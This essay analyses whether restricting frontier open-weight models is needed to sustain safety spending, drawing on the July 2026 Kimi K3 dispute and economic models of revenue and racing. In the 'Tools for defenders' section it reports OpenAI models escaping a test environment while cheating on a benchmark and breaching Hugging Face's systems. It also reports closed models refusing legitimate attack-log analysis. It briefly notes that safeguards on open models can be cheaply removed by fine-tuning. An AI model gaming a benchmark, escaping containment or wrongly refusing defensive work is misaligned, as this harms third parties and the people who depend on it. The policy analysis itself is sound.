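# Whether Restricting Access to Frontier Model Weights Is Needed to Sustain Safety Investment

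## What the claim says and what it assumes

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models and do much of the work of keeping such models safe. Most of them keep their best models on computers that they or their partners control, and charge customers for access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish strong models for anyone to download. One argument in AI policy is that if free models draw customers away from the developers that charge for access, those developers will lose the money that funds their safety work, so somebody has to restrict access to frontier models. Whether that conclusion follows depends on assumptions about markets, company budgets and who else might pay for safety work.

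### Weights, hosted access and distillation

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is far too large for a laptop, but a cloud company can run the model.

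An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, and can attach conditions to the download. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer and its hosts. Customers type into an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. The developer can charge for this access, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. It can also watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this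 control over both payment and use. Nobody can recall a published model, and users can get round its built-in safeguards by training it a little further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a research report on open-weight models, points out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The commercial case and the safety case for closed weights therefore both rest on the developer's control of the model, which is one reason people find it hard to tell which case a company is making.

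A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the developer sends large numbers of questions to the model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model is disputed. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains of its Kimi K3 model, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

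Safety investment includes the money, computing power, staff and time that go into alignment research (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. Time is included because a developer with a comfortable lead can hold a model back for another month of testing, which it may feel unable to do with a rival close behind.

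### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available and said it further narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company still promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

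On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived plans in Washington to push Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. Officials had drawn up several such plans in 2025, but colleagues worried about innovation had blocked them all. One plan would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. After the plans were revived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. The same week, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open models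 and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the distinction between these and covert distillation as groundwork for action against particular firms. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below other frontier models in cyber capabilities, so how close it was to the frontier depended on which capabilities were measured.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and argued that openness serves competition and security. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir signed at once. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. By early August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive,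 Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and instead wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the same day.

The sides did not divide neatly by business model. OpenAI signed the letter days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei conceded that banning American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His statement did not argue that safety needs protected revenue, though Anthropic might have had the most to gain from that argument.

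### Withholding and legal restriction

A developer can keep its own weights private without any law, by not publishing them. There is little dispute over whether closed developers should remain free to do this, since the July letter did not ask anyone to publish. But withholding protects a developer's prices only while nobody else gives away something nearly as good, and Anthropic's choices don't affect what Moonshot puts online. The harder question is therefore whether a government must limit releases by other developers, or the use of those releases.

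Such a legal restriction can take quite different forms, and they do not protect the same things:

- A ban on publication binds developers within the government's reach. An American ban would stop Meta, Nvidia and other domestic publishers of open weights, and leave Moonshot free to publish.
- A ban on use binds customers. American companies would have to drop Kimi K3, and some would presumably go back to paying closed developers, while others would pick an American open model. Customers abroad could carry on as before.
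- A condition on release, such as a safety test, might keep one model off the market and let the next one through. An essay at Tech Policy Press takes roughly this line: it calls a ban on open models a terrible idea and denies that open models should escape duties to reduce risk.

A ban on use is probably the restriction that would most help closed developers' domestic revenue. But it protects only weakly against misuse because, as Amodei argued, the people who would carry out an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Someone who supports a restriction for its effect on revenue cannot assume that it also reduces danger directly.

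Legal limits can also fall on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* puts the outage at nearly three weeks. A government can cause a hosted model to be taken offline in this way, but Anthropic could not have switched the models off if their weights had already been public.

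### What the US government has done since

By early December 2026 the federal government had neither banned publishing open weights nor generally barred American companies from using Chinese ones. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies may submit closed models for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The September advisory from the three security agencies recommended defences against distillation but no action against models already published.

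Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the threatened Entity List designations had not come by mid-October. It is unclear how much they would have achieved, because Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, is on the list and the House committees still complained that the weights of its newest model are publicly available.

Congress has gone further, but so far only in proposals. The House committees' report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists among them a ban on Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work, and their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A narrower Department of Homeland Security order already keeps the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems. The administration was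 also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Reuters report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, added that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies.

The most forceful measure is a rule on remote access to advanced American processors, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Guidance issued on 1 December gave some data-centre operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule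 does not restrict publishing weights, but it may hold back open rivals more than anything officials discussed in July. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind the frontier, could fall as much as nine months behind. These are forecasts, partly from unnamed sources, and Chinese developers are working to move their training onto domestic chips.

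### The claim in five steps

During the July dispute the economic argument came most sharply from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In his view open-weight models slow the advance of the frontier, because investors will not put billions into the next training run if a free competitor soon matches the result. cloudmagazin (2026) sets out this reasoning, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects it as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Ball's argument is about investment in general. To turn it into an argument about safety one has to add several premises, and the full claim then runs like this:

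1. Safety work depends on the income of frontier developers.
2. That income depends on closed weights.
3. Open-weight rivals reduce it.
4. Developers would spend the lost income, or a meaningful part of it, on safety.
5. Nothing else could replace what safety work loses.

"Income" has to include money from investors as well as customers, since investors pay now in the hope of later sales. This connects Ball's argument to the second and third steps. The argument doesn't support the fourth step, which concerns how safety spending changes when income changes, rather than the average share of income spent on safety. In an invented example, a developer receives 50 billion dollars a year and spends 2 percent of it, 1 billion, on safety. Open rivals then take away a tenth of its income. The 2 percent figure doesn't determine how much the safety budget would fall. If every budget shrinks in proportion,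 it falls by 100 million dollars. If the company protects safety and cuts marketing instead, it doesn't fall at all. If managers see safety as the easiest thing to cut, it could fall by several times as much.

The claim depends on all five steps. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. The steps are not independent, because open rivals are more likely to reduce income if it depends heavily on closed weights. The figure therefore only illustrates how five plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

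The last step is that the restriction is needed. Suppose the first four steps are true and the developer in the example does cut 100 million dollars of safety work. A restriction that prevented the cut would be helpful, but it would be needed only if there were no other way to get that work done. A tax on developers, a public research programme or a legal duty to spend might also achieve this. If any of them would, the claim fails even though its assumptions about the market are correct. The restriction could still be defended as one useful policy among several, but its supporters would then have to show that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition and research, and that it is better than the alternatives.

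The November chip rule shows a second way the last step could fail. A government might protect closed developers' income without restricting weights, by slowing their rivals' training or making distillation harder. But outside money is a poor substitute for some parts of safety investment. A grant can pay for researchers and computing power, but it can't give a developer three more months before a competitor catches up. The last step could therefore be false for research budgets and still be true for lead time.

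## The case that closed weights pay for safety work

Closed weights could support safety work in three ways, each under a different condition. If customers have no good free alternative, the only seller of a model earns a margin on it and can spend some of that margin on safety. If rivals are well behind, the developer can also delay a release with less risk of being overtaken. The third way requires only that the developer host its own model, which lets it keep improving the safeguards after release and charge customers for that work. Because the conditions differ, one of these arguments can fail without undermining the others.

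### Income above running cost

Training a frontier model is expensive, and the developer pays for it before it has any customers. Answering each customer's question afterwards costs comparatively little. If the weights are public, any cloud company can host the model, and competition between hosts will tend to push the price close to the running cost. That leaves the developer little to cover training, let alone safety work. A developer that keeps its weights private has no competitors selling the same model. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a University of Florida paper, notes that such a developer can charge for API use, subscriptions, and customised versions. It concludes that, other things being equal, closing a model brings in more revenue in the short run.

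OpenAI made the income argument directly in June 2020, when it began selling access to its models. The first reason it gave for not open-sourcing them was that commercial sales help pay for its research, safety and policy work. But this explanation covers only OpenAI's choice about its own weights, and it groups safety spending with spending on AI research in general.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) traced the economics behind this argument to Joseph Schumpeter's work of the 1940s. A firm that cannot stop others from using its ideas cannot collect their full value, so research may depend on some monopoly profit. Bostrom therefore thought that a general rule pushing developers towards openness might reduce spending on research and development. He was unsure, because developers would still have several incentives to do research.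 Copying takes time, so the first firm to have an idea enjoys a short monopoly. A firm can also give its software away and sell support for it. Researchers like to publish, which helps an open laboratory to recruit. He concluded that openness could either speed up or slow down technical progress.

Bostrom was more favourable to a single developer choosing openness on its own, which he thought would plausibly speed up progress. But he assumed that the money this developer gave up would otherwise have gone to consumption with no effect on technical progress. Proponents of the income argument reject that assumption because they think the money would have paid for research, including some on safety. Bostrom also mentioned a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, philanthropic open innovation lowers growth by driving out a disproportionate amount of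 commercial innovation. This is the closest his paper comes to the current worry about free Chinese models.

However, he used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and findings, which doesn't quite match today's dispute over weights. A developer that publishes weights gives its rivals a finished model, but doesn't necessarily show them how to make the next one.

### A formula for the loss

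A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, contains a simple formula for what a free rival costs a closed developer. Its author, who writes as jessicata, imagines one company selling a closed model while the best open model costs nothing to use:

revenue = n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

- n is the number of customers, all of whom are alike.
- m is the number of days for which the company sells the model.
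- x is the cost of training the best open model.
- y is the cost of training the closed model, and is larger than x.
- f converts a training cost into a value for the customer. f(x) is what a day's use of a model that cost x to train is worth to one customer, in dollars, provided the developer spent the money efficiently.

A customer can always use the open model and get f(x) for free, so the most they will pay for the closed model is the difference in value between the two models. jessicata assumes the company charges that full difference.

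As an invented example, suppose the closed model cost $100 million to train and is worth $3 a day to each of 1 million customers over 120 days. After covering the training cost, the company spends a tenth of the remainder on safety.

| | Open model worth $1 a day | Open model worth $2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price per customer per day | $2 | $1 |
| Revenue | $240 million | $120 million |
| Left after training | $140 million | $20 million |
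| Safety budget at 10% | $14 million | $2 million |

When the open model improves, revenue halves but the safety budget falls by six-sevenths. Training costs the same in both columns, so the whole loss comes out of what is left after training. At an open value of about $2.17 a day, nothing is left. If this is roughly how developers budget, a modest improvement in free models could do a lot of damage to safety work, and I think this is the best point in favor of the income argument. But the argument depends heavily on the budgeting rule. If a company set aside a tenth of its revenue for safety before paying for training, its safety budget would only halve, from $24 million to $12 million.

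### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores the cost of running the models, but this changes the margin only if one model costs more to run than the other. If both cost the same amount per customer per day, a user of the open model has to pay a host that amount, so the closed developer can raise its price by as much, and its margin is still f(y) − f(x). If the closed model costs 50 cents more per customer per day, the two margins in the example fall to $1.50 and 50 cents, and in the second case the company no longer recovers its training cost.

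Switching costs help a closed developer keep customers and charge more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a business that adapts a developer's model for its own users and gets better at this with practice. Much of what it learns is specific to that model, so it has a reason to stay when a competitor appears. If moving to the open model would cost each customer the equivalent of 50 cents a day, the closed developer could charge $1.50 instead of the $1 in the second column, which would bring its revenue to $180 million and its safety budget to $8 million. Customers do seem to pay for more than a gap in quality. According to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, closed models took about 96 percent of revenue on OpenRouter, a small marketplace for access to models, in mid-2025, at roughly six times the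 price of open ones.

The most damaging omission is competition between closed developers. jessicata points out that two companies with equally good closed models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, but sets the problem aside because models specialise, so each may have something like a monopoly in its niche. Where they don't specialise, the open model may make no difference. Suppose a second closed developer offers a model worth $2.90 a day and will sell it for barely above running cost. The leader can then charge a margin of about 10 cents, which is $12 million over the 120 days, whether the free model is worth $1 or $2. An open model takes income from a closed developer only where it is the customer's next-best option. Restricting open weights would therefore restore the margin only in parts of the market where closed rivals had not already competed it away.

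Jessicata lists further omissions, including customers who value AI differently, uncertainty about when the next open model will appear, and the help that open models give to developers training closed ones. That help lowers a closed developer's costs and so partly offsets the lost revenue. The 10 percent that goes to safety is a separate assumption made outside the formula, and the argument depends on it as much as on the market model.

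### Lead time

A developer can have a large safety budget but no time to use it. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test, and that the developer can't start on until the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be ahead, but one with several competitors a few weeks behind would lose its lead, perhaps to a competitor that skips the work. The more competitors near the frontier, the more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

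Bostrom made a similar point about safeguards that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with plenty of slack could use it. He expected openness to remove that slack, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. This was his main reason for thinking that openness about science and code could be harmful in the last stages of AI development, although he thought the harm might be small earlier on.

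The pressure he described is now familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to put numbers on the effect of rivals. Each laboratory in his model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the danger of a catastrophe that would ruin every laboratory. Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For one of N competing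 laboratories, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With three laboratories and Gan's values (r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule moved all three together, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25 percent.

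Adding laboratories makes this worse in Gan's model, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two laboratories, this progress takes 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, it takes 18 months and the chance is 75 percent, and with four, it takes 14.6 months and the chance is 81 percent. Gan took the speed and danger of the three-laboratory case from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the actual risk. When he held fixed the danger that each laboratory adds, more competitors did not always make each one race harder, but total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

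So far this supports the lead-time argument. But Gan also considers a world in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, and there the race stops. No laboratory can gain a lead by moving faster, because its findings advance the frontier for all of them. They slow down to the pace of the common rule, which takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan is clear that real releases are different. They come late, laboratories keep some of their research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. A release like Kimi K3 looks to me more like the arrival of a trailing competitor than a step towards immediate publication by everyone. Partial openness could then combine the disadvantages of openness and secrecy. Still, the model shows only that a race between closed laboratories is a bad arrangement, which doesn't make closed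 weights the safest one.

Restricting open weights would lengthen the leading group's lead over everyone else without giving any member of the group a lead over the others. This is a problem for anyone using lead time as a reason for the restriction. If every open-weight developer disappeared tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a race between two firms. When the hazard is low, both developing at full speed is a stable outcome, and no stable outcome has them permanently going slowly together from a tied position. Faster progress on safety doesn't remove the racing outcome.

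If one developer has a secure lead, another is behind and may respond by developing less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Exploratory analyses linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the history of play. Unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to catch up, but became less common when the private risk was very high. A stylised game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests considering how followers will behave as well as the leader.

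A developer's willingness to risk safety also depends on how much it minds losing. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises their work. Enmity in the model runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At 1 the two are equally bad, so each of three evenly matched firms values a safe outcome only for its one-in-three chance of winning, and has good reason to gamble on safety. At 0 each firm values a safe outcome in full, whoever wins. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom applied the same idea in favour of openness, reasoning that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

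### Upkeep after release

Safeguards need maintenance because users keep finding new ways around them. A developer that hosts its own model can include the cost of this work in the price, so customers fund it for as long as it continues. The developer also learns from how customers use the model. When OpenAI launched its API, it expected problems in real use to guide how it deployed later systems. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that income and cannot make users install a fix. Dario Amodei made the technical part of this argument in Anthropic's July statement, writing that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or to monitor their use.

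In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a weakness in the commercial half of the case. One company provides a model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when it fails, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. A safer model is worth more to the businesses, so the provider can earn something from safety even if no blame ever falls on it, but it has to share the gain. Suppose a safety improvement would cost $6 million and save the businesses $10 million. If bargaining splits the saving evenly, the provider gets $5 million, which is less than the improvement costs, so it doesn't make it. Tsoy finds more generally that the provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. A legal minimum raises spending,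 though a strict one could cut profits enough to drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes, where the incentive is probably even weaker. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it gains very little from a filter that stops another of the AI developer's customers from planning a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less reason to invest against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. Revenue from upkeep will therefore probably pay for the safety that customers notice, but much less reliably for protection against the worst misuse.

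Selling upkeep doesn't require closed weights either. *Beyond the Binary* describes Protect AI, a security company whose scanning tools have found vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models. Palo Alto Networks, a larger firm, was in the process of buying it. Such tools help people who want to run an open model safely, but they don't stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it. A closed host keeps an advantage here because its safeguards also apply to users who don't want them.

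This is a good reason for a developer to withhold its own weights, but a poor one for stopping others from publishing theirs. Anthropic can maintain the safeguards on its own models whatever Moonshot publishes. Free competing models affect that maintenance only indirectly, by drawing away the customers who pay for it, so the argument again depends on income.

### Less income also slows capabilities

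The revenue formula comes from a forum post by jessicata, who used it to argue that better open models reduce the incentive to race, or leave it unchanged. This is the main objection to the income argument. A developer that loses income has less to spend on everything, including making its models more powerful, and people who think AI is advancing too fast may count that as a gain for safety.

The argument depends on how much revenue a better model would add. If the company upgrades from a model that cost y to one that cost z, its extra revenue is n × m × (f(z) − f(y)), which doesn't depend on the open model. In the earlier example, moving from a model worth $3 a day to one worth $5 adds $240 million whether the open model is worth $1 or $2. The open model matters only if it is about to overtake the company's current model. Suppose an open model worth $1 a day will be replaced after 60 days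 by one worth $4. The company then earns $300 million if it upgrades and $120 million if it doesn't, so the upgrade adds $180 million. If the upgrade costs $200 million, the company goes ahead in the earlier example but not in this one.

Dean Ball makes much the same prediction when he complains that open weights slow the frontier. Closed developers would have trouble agreeing that this is bad, since their own leaders have begun to ask for a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the industry may have to pace development so that society can prepare.

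The strength of the objection depends on what a poorer developer cuts. Suppose it halves both its capability spending and its safety spending, and that progress on each is proportional to spending. It then takes twice as long to reach any given level of capability and has done the same amount of safety work by then. Academic and government researchers whose budgets did not shrink have done twice as much as they otherwise would have by that point, so on balance the loss of income has helped. Diminishing returns needn't change this. With the functional forms that Gan assumes, halving the shares of computing power for capability and safety would initially slow capability progress by about 29 percent and safety learning by about 15 percent.

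But the company may not cut training and safety spending equally. In the worked example, it spends $100 million on training in both cases, while safety spending falls from $14 million to $2 million. A developer that treats the next training run as a matter of survival would behave this way, and the lost income would then make things worse, because capabilities would advance as before with less safety work. The income argument needs a pattern like this. Otherwise, its supporters have to explain why slower capabilities progress would not make up for the smaller safety budget.

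It also matters whether anyone else slows down, and readers of jessicata's post raised doubts about this. One imagined a company that would prefer not to push the frontier, but might go slowly while it had no free competitor, race once an open model came close, and go bankrupt if the open model caught up. As the discussion brought out, this requires some nonlinearity in the company's preferences. Another thought that open models could strengthen the incentive for governments even as they weakened it for companies. A government that had given up on catching the leaders might try again once its researchers had a near-frontier model to learn from, and it would care much less about profit. A third expected founders to be too confident of success to slow down soon, even if their prospects were poor.

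I think the objection is strong against the income argument alone but much weaker against the lead-time argument. If a closed developer slows down for lack of money while open-weight rivals carry on, the frontier may advance more slowly, but the developer loses the lead it was supposed to use for safety work.

### Who holds the claim

Few if any prominent people seem to have publicly defended the full claim that safety work depends on developers' income and that a legal restriction is therefore needed. People mostly hold parts of it. OpenAI made the income argument in 2020 for withholding its own weights, and in July 2026 it signed the letter against premature restrictions on other people's weights. Ball's argument was about investment in general, not safety. Bostrom set out the lead-time argument but called his conclusions tentative. He wanted developers to be open about their safety techniques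 in any case, and he did not propose to stop anyone from publishing.

Anthropic has made a similar argument about lead time, but for countries. It argued in a May 2026 essay that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and evasion of export controls, and that this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that his worry about racing and his support for export controls were not really opposed. None of this requires restricting open weights. In the July statement, Amodei said his main concern was powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, and he called it irrelevant to that concern whether their models are open. One can doubt his assurance that he never sought protection from competition, but it is not Anthropic's stated position that sustaining safety investment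 requires restricting access to frontier model weights.

Critics sometimes describe the financial motive more plainly than closed developers do. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi, an academic whose research relies on open models, argues that closed laboratories oppose them because of how the laboratories make money. But he grants that a stable group of large developers may make regulation and certification easier. That would be a reason to value such developers even if none of their income went to safety.

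## The case that open weights serve safety better

If a few large developers hold all the most capable models, regulators have fewer companies to watch, as Artzi observed, but everyone else depends on those companies being careful and competent. The July open letter that Microsoft published bases its safety case on this dependence. The signatories admit that open weights carry risks but think prohibition would be the wrong response. They argue that open models let outsiders find faults, give defenders tools to match the attackers', and keep society from relying on a handful of systems.

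If supporters of open weights are right, the first step of the income claim looks weaker, because safety work would depend less on the income of frontier developers. Universities, security companies and customers could do much of it on models they did not pay to train.

### Outside scrutiny

A researcher studying a closed model through its API sees only its answers, and the developer may change or retire the model between experiments. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's internal computations, retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, and share the exact version so that colleagues can repeat the work. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly says that some research needs deeper access than closed models may offer. The report recommended that the government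 monitor open weights rather than restrict them, according to Longterm Wiki's *Open Source AI Safety*.

The signatories compare this with open-source software, where many people read the code and find its bugs. But the comparison is weaker for repairs. When a volunteer finds a bug in Linux, the project can fix the code and users can install the new version. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a University of Florida paper, notes that outside developers mostly improve the next generation of an open model, not the current release. Copies already downloaded keep the flaw, and someone who finds it useful has no reason to update. Outside scrutiny is therefore more useful for learning how models fail and building better successors than for containing a dangerous model that is already public.

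In a world with only open models, researchers would know more about how models work but less about what people do with them, because a developer has no usage records when its model runs on other people's machines. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's control of the system Claude runs on. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

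### Tools for defenders

An incident earlier the same month provides the best evidence for the signatories' point about defence. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face then asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. CBS News reports that the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, says the model helped Hugging Face analyse and contain the intrusion.

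This is one case, but it shows that safeguards meant for the general public can stop a legitimate defender when delay is harmful. It also shows that a closed model can cause serious harm without anyone stealing or publishing its weights. However, the obstacle for Hugging Face was the refusal, and closed developers could prevent such refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance. An open model that will analyse an attack for Hugging Face may also help somebody else prepare one.

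Amodei rejects the general claim that broad access favours defenders, calling the opposite "at least as likely" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably differs by field. A company can patch its software within days, whereas defending a population against a new virus takes years.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that closed developers can cut off a dangerous user only if that user is their customer. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. He claims that the people Amodei worries about were never customers, but the accounts that Anthropic banned suggest that some of them were. His argument is stronger when he says that two million open models are already on Hugging Face and that many run on a laptop, since a banned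 user can switch to one of those. How much that matters depends on how much weaker they are than the model the user has lost.

### A few points of failure

The signatories also argue that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates single points of failure. Suppose every model has a 5 percent chance each year of developing a fault serious enough to take it out of service. If all the hospitals in a country rely on one model, there is a 5 percent chance each year that they all lose it at once. If they are spread evenly over ten models with independent faults, the average share of hospitals affected each year is still 5 percent, and at least one model fails in about 40 percent of years, but the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. Most countries would accept more frequent partial outages to avoid a total one. Anthropic's customers had neither Mythos 5 nor Fable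 5 for nearly three weeks in June, which gives some idea of the disruption a total outage could cause.

A greater variety of models increases the risk of misuse. Suppose each of the ten models has an independent 5 percent chance of having poor safeguards. An attacker needs only one such model, and has about a 40 percent chance of finding one. Having more models protects against outages and shared blind spots, but it also gives attackers more models to search for weaknesses. The signatories don't separate these two cases, even though a policy that helps with one can make the other worse.

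The example also assumes that the models fail independently. NTIA warned that one widely adopted open model could create its own monoculture, in which many products share the same faults. It also saw a risk that open weights would make the market look more competitive than it is, while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. In 2024 the agency thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition between the most advanced developers, because few organisations could afford to train such models. Kimi K3 has made that judgement look dated. The agency expected the main benefit to go to businesses building products on open models. It also mentioned that reliance on open models could weaken incentives for capital-intensive research, a mild version of the complaint Dean Ball made two years later.

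Artzi values variety because he thinks it may keep AI from settling into a single mode of thinking and may spread power more widely. He also thinks models that people run on their own devices could slow the loss of privacy and autonomy. His most ambitious suggestion is that an open community would be more likely to rethink how models are built and used, and might in this way overcome many of the risks of current methods. He hopes for this result, which has not been shown, but a closed developer is unlikely to spend its safety budget on such rethinking because its business is built on the current methods. Artzi discloses that he works for Google DeepMind and says he writes only as a Cornell professor.

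### Who signed, and what they gain

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, and most of the companies among them had an obvious commercial reason to sign. Forlini doubts that any side is speaking purely from principle. She points out that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers but want to depend on it less, so developers and users of open models could become Nvidia's main market. Replit, which builds a programming service on other companies' models, wants cheaper models that it can customise. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone would welcome.

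Google and OpenAI are harder to explain, since both publish some open-weight models but keep their best ones closed. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who has campaigned for open models for years, writes in argmin's *Public Intelligence* that a ban on open models would have benefited only Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless signed against it. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, may have feared a government that decides which models firms can offer. Axios adds that restrictions could raise the cost of AI and limit its adoption, which would put pressure on the leading developers' margins too.

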